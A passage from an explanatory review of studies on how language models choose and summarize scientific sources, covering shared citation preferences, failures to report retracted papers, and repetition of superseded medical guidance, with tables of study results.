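Some accounts of this research say that models prefer newer work. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), for example, summarizes Algaba and colleagues' findings as a strong preference for "highly cited, more recent works". Algaba and colleagues' study of 10,000 papers does report that GPT-4o's references were more recent than the human ones, which seems to contradict both their earlier study and Liu and colleagues' result.

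Most of the conflict disappears when the fabricated references are excluded. In the 10,000-paper study, the fabricated references made GPT-4o's lists look recent. The real ones had the same median publication year as the human authors' references. GPT-4o cited less work from before 2000 than people did, more from 2000 to 2012, and less from the most recent years. Naser also found that the real references were older than the fabricated ones, at 11.7 years on average compared with 10.5.

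The age of the papers in each test explains most of the remaining difference between the studies. The 10,000 papers came out between 1999 and 2021, so GPT-4o's training data could have covered nearly everything they cited. The other two studies used new papers in fast-moving fields, and these papers cited work that was mostly or entirely missing from the models' training data. Compared with those citations, almost any model without search will appear to favour older work.

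Models working from memory are also unreliable when asked directly for recent research. Across the ten models Naser tested, 74% of references failed a check against databases when the request was for recent work, compared with 55% when it was for foundational work. Many of the failed references were probably real papers with slightly wrong details, but every model did worse on recent work.

When a model can search, the age of the papers it cites depends heavily on which ones its software can open. According to Academica's *Gen AI’s production of “missing-middle” literature reviews harms research*, Mya Poe and Dylan Dryer argue that AI-written reviews have a "missing middle" because the tools can't reach many papers from the 1990s to the early 2020s. Al Kalbani and colleagues tested this in July and August 2026 by asking five tools, running GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, to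 find every article containing the phrase "Spanish plume". Together, the tools found 78% of the articles in the study's collection from 2020 onwards, but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. The collection's four articles from before 1995 are too few to show whether coverage improves again for the oldest work.

Al Kalbani and colleagues then ran two of the tools with and without a university library login. For Codex, the login raised the share of pre-2000 articles found from 28% to 72%, and the share from 2020 onwards from 59% to 74%. Paywalls and similar barriers had therefore caused nearly all of Codex's tilt towards recent work. Claude Code also improved greatly, but still found only 39% of the pre-2000 articles, compared with 93% of the newest. Even with equal access, a search engine or model may rank documents partly by date.

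When the tools received all 102 articles and only had to decide which to cite, they did not share a preference for older or newer work. The median publication year was 2015 for the whole collection, 2012 for the articles Codex cited, 2016 for NotebookLM's and 2017 for Claude Code's. Codex leaned towards older work and cited only two of the six articles from 2020 onwards that the human reviewers had marked as making substantial use of the concept.

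| Study | Task | Comparison | Age of the models' references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algaba and colleagues, 166 papers | Fill in the citations in machine learning papers from 2022 and 2023 | The authors' own references | Older |
| Algaba and colleagues, 10,000 papers | Suggest a reference list for papers from 1999 to 2021 | The authors' own references | Newer overall, but the same median year for real references |
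| Liu and colleagues | Replace one citation sentence in papers from 2025 | The authors' citations of the same type | 1.6 to 3.3 years older for contrasting citations |
| Al Kalbani and colleagues, search | Find all articles that use a phrase | A collection of 102 articles | Tilted towards 2020 onwards, much less so for Codex after a library login |
| Al Kalbani and colleagues, synthesis | Write a review from the 102 articles | The same collection | Median of 2012, 2016 or 2017, against 2015 |

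There is stronger evidence that models favour popular papers than that they favour old ones. Even when a tool chooses good papers, its summary can be wrong. All three tools cited the 1968 article that first described the Spanish plume as warm, dry air above a moist layer, but one of them described the plume itself as moist, an error also found in several of the later articles.

### Eleven models, one taste

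If models chose different papers, a reader could get a broader view of a field by asking several models. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models' choices differ in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (August 2026). They collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small model to imitate a larger one. They kept the titles and abstracts but invented the authors' names, shuffled the publication years, and hid the journals and citation counts. A model could therefore favour famous papers only by recognizing them from the text.

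For each of 120 writing tasks, a model saw 30 randomly chosen papers from this set and could cite at most ten. Without that limit, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 and showed no measurable preference. The eleven models included GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. As a baseline, Alemohammad and colleagues calculated what would happen if each model cited the same number of papers but picked them at random.

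Every model concentrated its citations on a minority of the papers. The twelve most-cited papers received between 23% and 30% of each model's citations, against 15.6% with random choice. Each model also never cited between 2 and 20 of the papers, although every paper came up about 30 times. If choice were random, with a one-in-three chance of selection each time, a paper that came up 30 times would never be selected in only about one in 190,000 cases.

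The models also largely agreed on which papers to favour. A single shared pattern accounted for 68% to 73% of the variation in their preferences, and models from different companies agreed almost as much as models from the same one. Asking several models would therefore help only a little. Even the best mixture of the eleven showed 55% of the excess concentration.

The experiment shows a shared taste in papers, but not a preference for classics. Alemohammad and colleagues included only papers with 50 to 500 citations, which left out obscure work and the field's canonical papers. They also shuffled the dates, so the main results cannot show whether the models prefer old or new work. The models may have absorbed researchers' opinions of these papers during training, or they may have arrived at similar judgments of what a useful abstract looks like, and the results fit either explanation. The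 results also come from one technical topic, where papers do not differ in strength of evidence the way a small psychology experiment differs from a large replication.

Alemohammad and colleagues also asked eight experts to choose from the same disguised papers, to see whether any informed reader would make similar choices. The experts' twelve favourite papers received 18.9% of their citations, close to the 18.7% expected from random choice on the smaller set of tasks they completed. All eleven models were well above that on the same tasks, and remained so when they only had to pick papers, without writing anything. But one expert completed 41 of the 53 tasks, so the comparison is mostly between eleven models and one person, who may have judged each task on its own merits or may have chosen without much care.

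## Do models notice that a paper has been retracted?

A summary can accurately report a relevant paper's result and still mislead the reader if the journal retracted the paper years ago. Retraction should be the easiest problem for a model to report, because it is public and dated, and mentioning it requires no judgment about the evidence. The first tests used models without search, which had to rely on stored knowledge. Later tests covered the chatbots and research tools people actually use, many of which can look up papers.

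### Rating retracted papers from memory

*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in September 2024. The researchers started from about 56,700 papers with a retraction or another recorded problem, and kept those that got the most attention in news media, Wikipedia and social media. A model should have had the best chance of learning about these retractions in training. The final sample had 217 papers. About 40 had not been retracted, but journals had corrected them or published expressions of concern, or critics had raised problems elsewhere.

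The model received each paper's title and abstract and graded the paper's quality from one star to four, using the UK's official criteria for assessing university research. It graded each paper 30 times, producing 6,510 reports. None of the reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or a relevant error. For 73% of the papers, the average grade fell between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading"). The model's knowledge cutoff explains little of this, because only eight of the papers were first seriously criticized after it.

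Thelwall and colleagues also mistakenly submitted two papers with a retraction notice in place of the abstract. GPT-4o mini gave these average scores of 1.01 and 1.13 stars. So the model could take a retraction into account when the notice was in the prompt, but it didn't connect the other papers' titles and abstracts with retractions that may have been in its training data.

The prompt never mentioned retraction, "because that's not what a user would do", Thelwall told Khedkar in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*. The test therefore measures whether the model mentions a retraction without being asked. If it doesn't, it could either lack the information or have it and leave it out. A human expert who saw only the abstract might also give a retracted paper a high grade, because a paper with invented data can have an excellent abstract.

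### Claims from retracted papers

A second test used questions closer to those people ask. Thelwall and colleagues took 61 claims from the retracted papers, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", and asked GPT-4o mini ten times whether each was true. They left out papers that journals had retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations. About two-thirds of the 610 answers were favourable. The model described the claim as true or probably true in 44% of answers, partly true in 13%, and consistent with research in nearly 10%. It called the claim false in only 1% of answers, and unestablished or unsupported in another 22%.

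The model's answers also varied when the same question was repeated. It called 12 of the claims true all ten times and 38 of them true at least once. For five of those 38, it also called the claim unproven or untrue at least once, so the answer a reader got could depend on chance. The model was consistently sceptical about five claims, all about health, three of them about COVID-19. Its training data may have included more text about these topics, or OpenAI may have trained it to be careful with them.

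A favourable answer isn't always wrong, because a claim from a retracted paper may still be true. Thelwall and colleagues singled out one claim as demonstrably false, that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah. The only fossil was a forgery, and the journal retracted the paper in 2012, but GPT-4o mini still endorsed the claim. They could not easily establish whether most of the other claims were true. They also did not test claims from sound papers for comparison, so a model that tends to agree with any plausible scientific statement, retracted or not, could have produced similar results.

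The reason for a retraction also matters, because a plagiarized finding may be correct, and a summary can then cite the original source. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) tallies the reasons given in the notices for about 12,650 papers. A notice can list several reasons. Errors or unreliable results appeared in 27% of cases, paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) or manipulated peer review in 22%, image problems in 17%, plagiarism in 11%, duplicate publication in 10%, and falsified or fabricated data in 7%. Plagiarism and duplication together cover at most about a fifth of these papers, so most of the favourable answers can't be justified on those grounds.

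### Asking models directly

A model may have learned about a retraction but mention it only when asked directly. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) put direct questions to three models that anyone can download and run without web access. The questions covered 161 papers from the earlier sample that journals had retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' knowledge cutoffs. GPT OSS 120B identified 29 of the papers as retracted (18%), Gemma 3 27B identified 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 19 (12%).

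The models tended to identify the same papers as retracted. All three identified 14, but the expected number would be less than one if their answers were independent. All three missed 125. This suggests that the models retained some information about a few retractions from training, probably because they learned from overlapping text.

The models may have known about more retractions than they reported because of how the prompt was worded. It told them to answer the question about each paper "from its title and abstract", and a typical reason for saying no was that the provided text didn't mention a retraction. A model that followed the instruction literally would give that answer even if it had learned about the retraction in training. The detection rates of 12% to 18% are therefore best read as results for this prompt, and a question that didn't point to the abstract might have produced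 higher rates.

When the models did recognize a retraction, their explanations were usually vague or wrong. Gemma 3 attributed the withdrawal of a well-known superconductivity paper to fabricated data and doubts about reproducibility. But according to the journal's notice, the paper had misrepresented the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing, and others had questioned the reliability of its electrical data.

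Thelwall also checked for false alarms, using 34,070 unretracted papers from eight journals of the open-access publisher MDPI. Given titles and abstracts, the three models wrongly called a paper retracted 28 times and answered correctly 48,803 times. Some false alarms included detailed but invented retraction notices. One notice had the wrong journal name and a false claim that the paper had copied text, equations and figures.

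These false alarms probably don't come from spotting real flaws. When Thelwall asked the models whether papers contained "clear errors", GPT OSS 120B answered yes for between 58% and 95% of papers, depending on the journal, and Gemma 3 for at least 97%. A model that reports errors in most papers can't usefully infer from a paper's contents that a journal has retracted it.

### How far to believe a reported retraction

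A false-alarm rate of about one in 1,700 sounds negligible, but retractions are also rare. If *b* is the share of papers that journals have retracted, *s* the share of retracted papers that the model recognizes, and *f* the share of sound papers that it wrongly calls retracted, then the chance that a reported retraction is real is

*P* = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

*Retractions of publications in radiomics* gives retraction rates for radiology of 3 to 10 per 10,000 papers, depending on the database, with a mean of 7.4. At the mean rate, about 740 of a million radiology papers would be retracted. Thelwall's three models recognized 73 retractions in 483 attempts, or 15%, so at that rate a model would identify about 112 of the 740. It would also wrongly flag about 573 sound papers. Only about 16% of the 685 flagged papers would have been retracted.

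Readers can't tell in advance which claims of retraction are false, so they can't act on Thelwall's suggestion that false claims are safe to ignore because they are unlikely to reflect errors in the paper. If the model flags a paper as retracted, the chance that the paper has been retracted rises from less than 0.1% to about one in six, so checking the journal's page is easily worth a minute. A "not retracted" result is much less informative. The model would miss about 628 of the 740 retractions, so when it classifies a radiology paper as not retracted, the chance of a retraction falls only from 7.4 to 6.3 in 10,000.

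When a model flags a paper as retracted, the chance that it is right depends on how common retractions are among similar papers. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) followed about 10.3 million biomedical papers that cited no retracted work, and journals later retracted 0.035% of them. Among papers that cited three or four retracted works, journals later retracted 0.83%. If a model had the same error rates in both groups, its flags would be right about 8% of the time in the first group and 69% of the time in the second.

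These estimates are probably too generous to the models, because the 161 retracted papers were unusually famous. Most retractions get no news coverage, so a model has fewer chances to learn about them. If a model recognized only 5% of ordinary retractions, the 16% for radiology would fall to about 6%. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because nearly half of the responses were missing or in an unusable format when Thelwall submitted full texts, and the missing answers might have had a different error rate.

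### A list with many retracted papers

False alarms are also much more common when the question raises suspicion. In 2025, Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots, including versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, a list of 132 publications and asked which had been retracted. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher who has one of the highest retraction counts on record. Another 50 were his most-cited unretracted papers, and the other 32 were by different researchers named J. Boldt.

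The chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers on average, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers and about 4.5% of the papers by other authors. This suggests that they relied partly on Boldt's reputation instead of information about each paper. Reputation can be useful evidence, but it is a poor substitute for each paper's retraction record when half of an author's listed papers have not been retracted.

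A flag was still fairly informative because so many papers in the list had been retracted. The averages imply up to 25 correct flags and about 10 false ones, so up to 71% of flags would be right. In an ordinary literature search, where retractions are much rarer, a false-alarm rate of 4.5% would make nearly all flags wrong. Among a million radiology papers, a chatbot that caught half of the retractions would flag 370 papers correctly and about 45,000 wrongly.

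Three months later, Metze and colleagues asked seven of the chatbots again, using both the original prompt and a shorter one. The answers had changed, and some chatbots now put papers in a middle category, with descriptions such as "worth double-checking". Metze considers this hedging useless in practice. The category could still save readers some work if most of the papers in it were retracted, but not if the chatbots assigned them more or less at random.

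### Five questions for nine free tools

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tried to imitate how someone explores a new topic. Between June and September 2025 they tested the free versions of six general chatbots and three research tools. They used the ten most cited retracted papers on record and the five most recently retracted when they drew up the list. Thirteen of the 15 were medical.

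For each paper, the researchers first asked for an overview of publications on its keywords and then for relevant articles. Next they gave the paper's title and authors and asked for a summary, then whether the paper had been retracted, and finally why. They asked each question twice. They counted an answer as wrong if it called a paper "controversial" without clearly stating that it had been retracted.

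| Tool | All five questions right (of 15 papers) | Retracted paper in overviews without a warning (of 15) | Score changed on repeat (of 75 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |

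The first column is a harsh measure because a tool must answer all five questions correctly for a paper to count. ChatGPT 5 scored 53%, which is what a tool would score if it answered each question correctly 88% of the time and its errors were independent. The second column is more relevant to summaries. Copilot did best on it despite having the lowest overall score of the general chatbots, and Claude did no better than two of the research tools.

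The second column has a weakness too, because a tool could avoid an error by failing to find the retracted paper. When Labenbacher and colleagues later gave the tools keywords from comparable sound papers, the tools found the target paper in up to 90% of cases. But these were newer versions, so the check can't show how many of the original omissions were due to the retractions.

None of the three research tools got all five questions right for any paper. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that the tools relied on databases that were slow to register retractions. The all-or-nothing score may also penalize tools that mainly summarize articles, since they may be unable to explain a retraction if the notice is a separate document. OpenEvidence, a medical tool that only health professionals can use, did well on overviews but poorly at identifying retractions. The test covered only 15 papers, so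 small differences between these tools mean little.

The tools differed more clearly in consistency. Asking a second time changed the score on 2 of 75 questions for ChatGPT 4 and on 19 for Consensus. One correct answer from Consensus about a retraction is therefore weak evidence that it would give the same answer again.

### Using a retracted paper in an answer

Most people who ask about a topic don't name a paper or ask whether it has been retracted, so the risk for them is that a tool will use a retracted paper as ordinary evidence. Weikuan Gu and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025). Labenbacher and colleagues describe the same study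 as finding unacknowledged use of retracted work in over 70% of prompts, which is hard to reconcile with those counts.

In June 2025, MIT Technology Review put questions based on the same 21 papers to four tools marketed for research. Elicit referred to 5 of the retracted papers, Perplexity to 11, Ai2 ScholarQA to 17 and Consensus to 18, all without noting the retractions. Consensus has since added retraction data.

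Each question came from a retracted paper, so that paper was often the best search match. The counts therefore don't measure how often ordinary questions lead to retracted work. They do show that in mid-2025 a tool could retrieve a retracted paper and summarize it without checking its status. This problem differs from the one in the tests without search because the paper's status was public and the software could have looked it up.

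In a larger study, *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 3 on 93 retracted papers about stem cells. They turned each paper's conclusion into a question about which study had reached it, so the right answer was to name the retracted paper. A good model would also disclose the retraction.

GPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and disclosed the retraction in 46 of them (62%). Grok 3 disclosed it in 32 of 69 (46%). Both rates are far above the 5.4% disclosure rate for post-retraction citations in PubMed Central. But this test was easier than most, because Yao and colleagues found the papers by searching for titles containing "retraction" or "retracted", so a model with access to those records could read the warning in the title. None of the three models called any of 20 sound papers retracted.

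DeepSeek-V3 used only one retracted paper, the fewest of the three, but it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers and in its answers about all 20 sound papers. A low count of retracted papers is reassuring only if the tool can find real papers.

A tool can also handle one retraction well and miss others. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, the librarian Aaron Tay tried many research tools on a retracted 2020 paper about informal mentorship of young scientists. Elicit, Ai2 ScholarQA and the "deep research" modes of several chatbots flagged the retraction, while scite, SciSpace, Undermind and Primo summarized the paper without mentioning it. However, Elicit and Ai2 ScholarQA had given no warnings in MIT Technology Review's test. The mentorship retraction was well publicized, so discussion of it may have been easier to find,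 but the tools may also have changed between the tests.

A summary may need to cite a retracted paper, for example to recount the history of a controversy. The retraction-aware score that Chauhan proposes therefore penalizes a system only when it uses retracted work as support without a warning. By that standard, GPT-4o answered well when it named a stem-cell paper and explained its retraction.

None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026, and the largest test without search used models that are now old or small. There is at least one recent failure, which McIntosh and Agrawal described in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (October 2026). Asked whether there was any trustworthy research on soy labels and taste, ChatGPT recommended a study by the food researcher Brian Wansink as "the most directly relevant" and described it as peer-reviewed. It didn't mention that the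 journal had retracted the study in April 2017, more than nine years earlier. A single answer can't show how common such failures are.

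## Do models repeat conclusions that newer evidence has changed?

Superseded conclusions are not labeled as such, so to test whether models repeat them, researchers need a field with records of its past conclusions, its current ones and when they changed. Medicine has better records of this kind than most fields. Cochrane, an international organization, publishes systematic reviews, which gather and appraise all the research on one question using a method fixed in advance, and it updates many of them as new evidence arrives. Medical societies also revise their guidelines for doctors on diagnosis and treatment.

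### Reviews that changed their verdict

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, built their test, MedRevQA, from 16,501 abstracts of Cochrane reviews published between 2000 and January 2024. GPT-4o mini turned each review's objective into a short question and its conclusion into one of three verdicts: "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked 100 entries and found 95% of the questions and 92% of the verdicts correct.

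Cochrane had never updated 12,122 of these reviews. The other 4,379 were successive versions of reviews on 1,535 questions, and the verdict changed for 512 of those questions (33%). These 512 questions form a second dataset, MedChangeQA, for which the annotators checked every verdict by hand. Vladika and colleagues also cite earlier research in which the conclusions of 20% to 30% of Cochrane reviews changed over time. The rate per update is lower than the rate per question because each of the 1,535 questions had nearly three versions on average. If each of the 512 verdicts changed only once, 18% of the 2,844 updates changed the verdict.

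One question whose answer changed is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children. In 2011 the reviewers concluded that large, well-designed trials were still needed. By 2019 they thought antibiotics may reduce the risk, although the benefit may be small and has to be weighed against increased bacterial resistance. The verdict changed from "not enough information" to "supported".

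A conclusion can also become less certain. In 2014 a Cochrane review strongly supported giving probiotics to preterm babies to prevent necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease. The 2023 update rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate and called for more large trials. When Vladika and colleagues asked Mistral 24B about this, it endorsed probiotics and cited the 2014 review. The model's training data may not have included the update, because the data for all eight models ended in 2023.

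### What would a guesser score?

Vladika and colleagues had eight models answer, from stored knowledge, 512 questions whose answers had changed with newer evidence. The share of outdated verdicts ranged from 32.0% for OLMo 2 13B to 40.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which they interpret as consistent reliance on outdated knowledge. The other models were GPT-4o, Mistral 24B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and two smaller models with extra medical training, PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral.

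These percentages are weak evidence for that conclusion. With three verdicts to choose from, a model that guessed at random would give the outdated one 33% of the time. A model that ignored the question and always gave the same verdict could score well above or below that:

| Answer to every question | Matches the outdated verdict | Matches the latest verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Supported" | 30% | 43% |
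| "Refuted" | 24% | 26% |
| "Not enough information" | 46% | 31% |

All eight models' results fall between 24% and 46%, the range that a model with no medical knowledge could produce. A model that often answered "not enough information" out of caution would look especially outdated, because that was the most common old verdict.

Another of Vladika and colleagues' measures, average recall, removes the effect of such preferences. For each of the three verdicts, it takes the questions where that verdict is correct and finds the share the model got right, then averages the three shares. A guesser scores 33.3% whichever verdict it favours, because its three shares add up to 100%. The eight models scored 35.3% to 39.8% against the outdated verdicts and 30.8% to 39.3% against the latest ones, so they did little better than guessing on either set. Six of the eight did better on the outdated verdicts,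 so there may be a slight pull towards old conclusions, but the gaps were only about 2 to 6 percentage points, and differences of that size could easily arise by chance with 512 questions.

Some of the wrong answers disagreed with both the older and the newer evidence. Llama 3.3 generated a recommendation against routine preventive malaria drugs for people with sickle cell disease in malarial areas. Vladika and colleagues present this as an outdated recommendation, but the 2006 review had found very little evidence for or against the drugs, and the 2019 review supported them.

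The difference between verdicts can also be small. GPT-4o mini had instructions to choose "supported" or "refuted" even when the reviewers had little certainty, but the tested models did not have those instructions. A model's answer of "not enough information" could therefore reasonably reflect the cautious 2019 conclusion about antibiotics, yet appear to repeat the 2011 review.

### Accuracy falls on newer questions

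Vladika and colleagues also grouped the full MedRevQA collection by year. The average score of five models was lower in every year after 2016 than in any year before it. A knowledge cutoff in 2023 can't explain a decline that begins six years earlier. The researchers suggest that the decline occurs because older findings are more common in training text.

Questions about newer reviews may also be harder, for example because the reviews cover narrower topics or reach more qualified conclusions. The scores depend partly on the mix of verdicts in each year. And a model may do worse on recent questions because it doesn't know the answers, rather than because it gives the old ones.

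A second dataset shows a similar decline, so the decline is less likely to be specific to Cochrane's reviews. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on guidelines published between 2008 and 2026. Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at each model's training cutoff. This is consistent with training data containing little about results published just before the cutoff.

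### Old advice against advice that nobody gave

TempoMed-Bench, the test that Guan and colleagues used, is also better suited to showing whether wrong answers are outdated. They collected successive versions of guidelines from the same medical societies and used language models to find recommendations that had changed. Each of the 721 resulting questions describes a clinical situation, names the society and the year of its guideline, and offers five options: the current recommendation, the earlier one, two plausible alternatives that match neither version, and "I don't know".

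If a model's mistakes were unrelated to old guidelines, it would choose the earlier recommendation about half as often as the two alternatives combined. Every model chose it more often than that. The table shows five of the 14 models tested, all without search. The remaining answers were invalid.

| Model | Current | Outdated | Two alternatives combined | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
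| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.2% | 22.7% | 18.8% | 0.4% |

GPT-5 chose the outdated option about ten times as often as the average alternative. This is much stronger evidence that models retain superseded advice than the MedChangeQA percentages are. But the alternatives weren't equally plausible. In one example, an invented option would automate a radiotherapy safety checklist and remove all human verification, which a well-informed reader could reject without knowing either guideline. The earlier recommendation was once considered good practice, so models will naturally choose it more often when they answer incorrectly.

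When GPT-5 chose a wrong recommendation, it chose the former standard 84% of the time. Whatever the cause, a reader would find that harder to recognize as wrong than an invented treatment. GPT-5 still chose the current recommendation nearly five times as often as the outdated one.

The models did much worse when the year in the question made the older advice correct. Guan and colleagues kept the clinical situation and answer options the same but changed the year to that of the earlier guideline. The models' accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level on current guidance. In a separate run of this comparison, GPT-5 answered 79.7% of the current questions correctly and 37.7% of the historical ones. Search tools narrowed this gap but did not close it.

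These models seem to favour newer advice whatever date a question asks about, either because they learned it better or because it looks like better medicine. If they had favoured older advice, they should have found the historical questions easier. Favouring newer advice is usually the right default for a patient, but it causes problems when a summary has to explain how advice changed, or why the doctors in an old trial treated people as they did.

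Guan and colleagues also asked models whether they agreed with the old and new recommendations in every year from 2000 to 2026. Ideally, a model would switch from the old recommendation to the new one in the year of the revision. GPT-5 did so in 3.6% of cases, and in 78% its answers followed no coherent pattern. The test is strict because each case combines 54 answers. To match the ideal pattern, a model also had to agree with the old recommendation as far back as 2000, although the oldest of the earlier guidelines dates from 2001.

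### Newer models and an old answer key

In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, published in August 2026, Huang, Quan and colleagues tested some models newer than GPT-5. Their SEER-Bench has 1,992 cancer cases in which the model must use current rules to assign a stage, a standard description of how advanced the cancer is. Claude Opus 4.6 was correct in 67.3% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 65.6%, GPT-5.4 in 65.1% and Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model, in 57.6%. These percentages don't show whether the errors were outdated stages or ordinary mistakes.

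Huang and colleagues also tested models on MedGUIDE, an older benchmark whose answers on lung cancer are now largely outdated because the guideline has changed so much. A model with current knowledge should often disagree with those answers, so high agreement suggests that a model is repeating outdated conclusions. GPT-5.4 agreed with them 82.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.1%, compared with 50.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. On liver cancer, where the guideline had not changed, the three models scored 89.3%, 90.5% and 73.8%.

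GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may therefore have given a lot of outdated advice on lung cancer. Or they may have seen MedGUIDE's questions during training and learned its answers. Deciding between these explanations would require examining the individual questions whose answers had changed.

When graded with the outdated answer key, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores far above Claude Opus 4.6 on lung cancer, possibly because it repeated more old advice. Other benchmarks with outdated keys could be misleading in the same way.

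### Updating with the new guideline in hand

A model that doesn't know about a revision could still handle it well when given the new guideline. In October 2026, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues tested this in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, using a benchmark called ChronoEvo. They started from Guan and colleagues' guideline histories and kept only pairs in which one document directly revised the other. GPT-5 extracted the substantive changes and then checked them in a separate pass. This produced 1,709 revisions from 275 guideline series. About a third added a new recommendation. Others changed a dose, a threshold, the eligible patients or the strength of the advice, and only 73 replaced one recommendation with another.

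Zeng and colleagues designed three conditions:

- With full evidence, the model received the clinical topic, the earlier recommendation and the relevant passages of the new guideline, and had to update the recommendation.
- With only the prior advice, it received the topic and the earlier recommendation, and had to state current guidance.
- In the closed-book condition, it received the topic alone.

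ChronoEvo tested Qwen3-4B in all three settings but reported scores only for the full-evidence setting. It therefore can't yet show how often models give old advice from stored knowledge, or whether seeing the old recommendation makes them more likely to repeat it. TempoMed remains the better evidence on closed-book answers.

GPT-5 graded each response on three points. A response recognized the revision if it reflected the direction or meaning of the change. It was clinically correct if it was consistent with the new recommendation. It fully incorporated the revision if it included every clinically important part, such as eligibility and dose. The fourteen models were three versions of GPT-5.6 and eleven open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families.

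| Model | Recognized the revision | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.1% | 91.0% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

Zeng and colleagues emphasize the gap between recognition, where a response reflects the direction of a revision, and full incorporation, where it includes every part. The gap was 20.1 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 26 to 37 points for the open models. Some gap is inevitable, because every response that fully incorporates a revision also counts as recognizing it, but a response can recognize a revision without fully incorporating it. The study judged recognition from the final answer and didn't ask the models what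 had changed, so the gap doesn't show that a model understood a revision and then failed to act on it.

The share of clinically incorrect answers, which is easier to interpret, was 8.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model was given the relevant passages and had only one recommendation to update. Summarizing a whole field involves many such updates, often from sources that disagree.

### Leaving out the new or keeping the old

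A model can fail to fully incorporate revised advice by leaving out part of the new advice or keeping part of the old. Qwen3-4B, the model that Zeng and colleagues studied most closely, failed to incorporate the whole revision in 41.5% of cases. It wrongly kept superseded guidance in only 5.9% of cases, about one in seven of those failures, and mixed incompatible parts of the old and new recommendations in 4.5%. Many of the other failures were omissions, such as a missing condition on who should receive a treatment.

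Other details also suggest that completeness was the main difficulty. The instructions asked for a concise recommendation, and longer new recommendations were harder to incorporate fully. An increase in length of one standard deviation roughly halved the odds of full incorporation.

Nearly a third of the revisions were additions, which leave less old advice to keep, so the 5.9% rate slightly understates the problem. Qwen3-4B retained outdated content in 3.0% of additions and about 7% of all other revisions. The rate was highest, at nearly 11%, when the new guideline changed the strength of a recommendation or extended it to more patients. In these cases, much of the old text is still right, and the model has to change one part of it. Many scientific updates also change only part of an earlier conclusion. Newer research on ego depletion, for example, narrowed the conditions under which the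 effect might appear.

Zeng and colleagues then tried a prompt that told Qwen3-4B to give updated evidence priority over older guidance. Answers that retained outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, or about 27 fewer out of 1,709, and answers that mixed old and new content fell from 4.5% to 2.7%. Clinically correct answers rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. Answers that fully incorporated the new evidence rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, a difference that could be chance. The prompt had no measurable effect on omissions, which were more common than retained advice.

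Zeng and colleagues don't give retention rates for the other models. If an answer that wrongly keeps old advice also counts as clinically incorrect, GPT-5.6 Sol's retention rate is at most 8.4%, and probably well below that.

GPT-5 both built the benchmark and graded the answers, so its mistakes could have affected the results twice. Two surgeons therefore graded 300 responses without seeing its grades. They judged that 92.3% recognized the revision, 79.3% were clinically correct and 52.0% fully incorporated the revision. GPT-5's grades put the last figure at 57.3%. Of the 144 responses the surgeons considered incomplete, they judged 83 clinically acceptable and 61 clinically incorrect. Many of the questions were outside the surgeons' specialties, and the sample deliberately included extra cases of some difficult types, so these rates don't apply to the whole benchmark.

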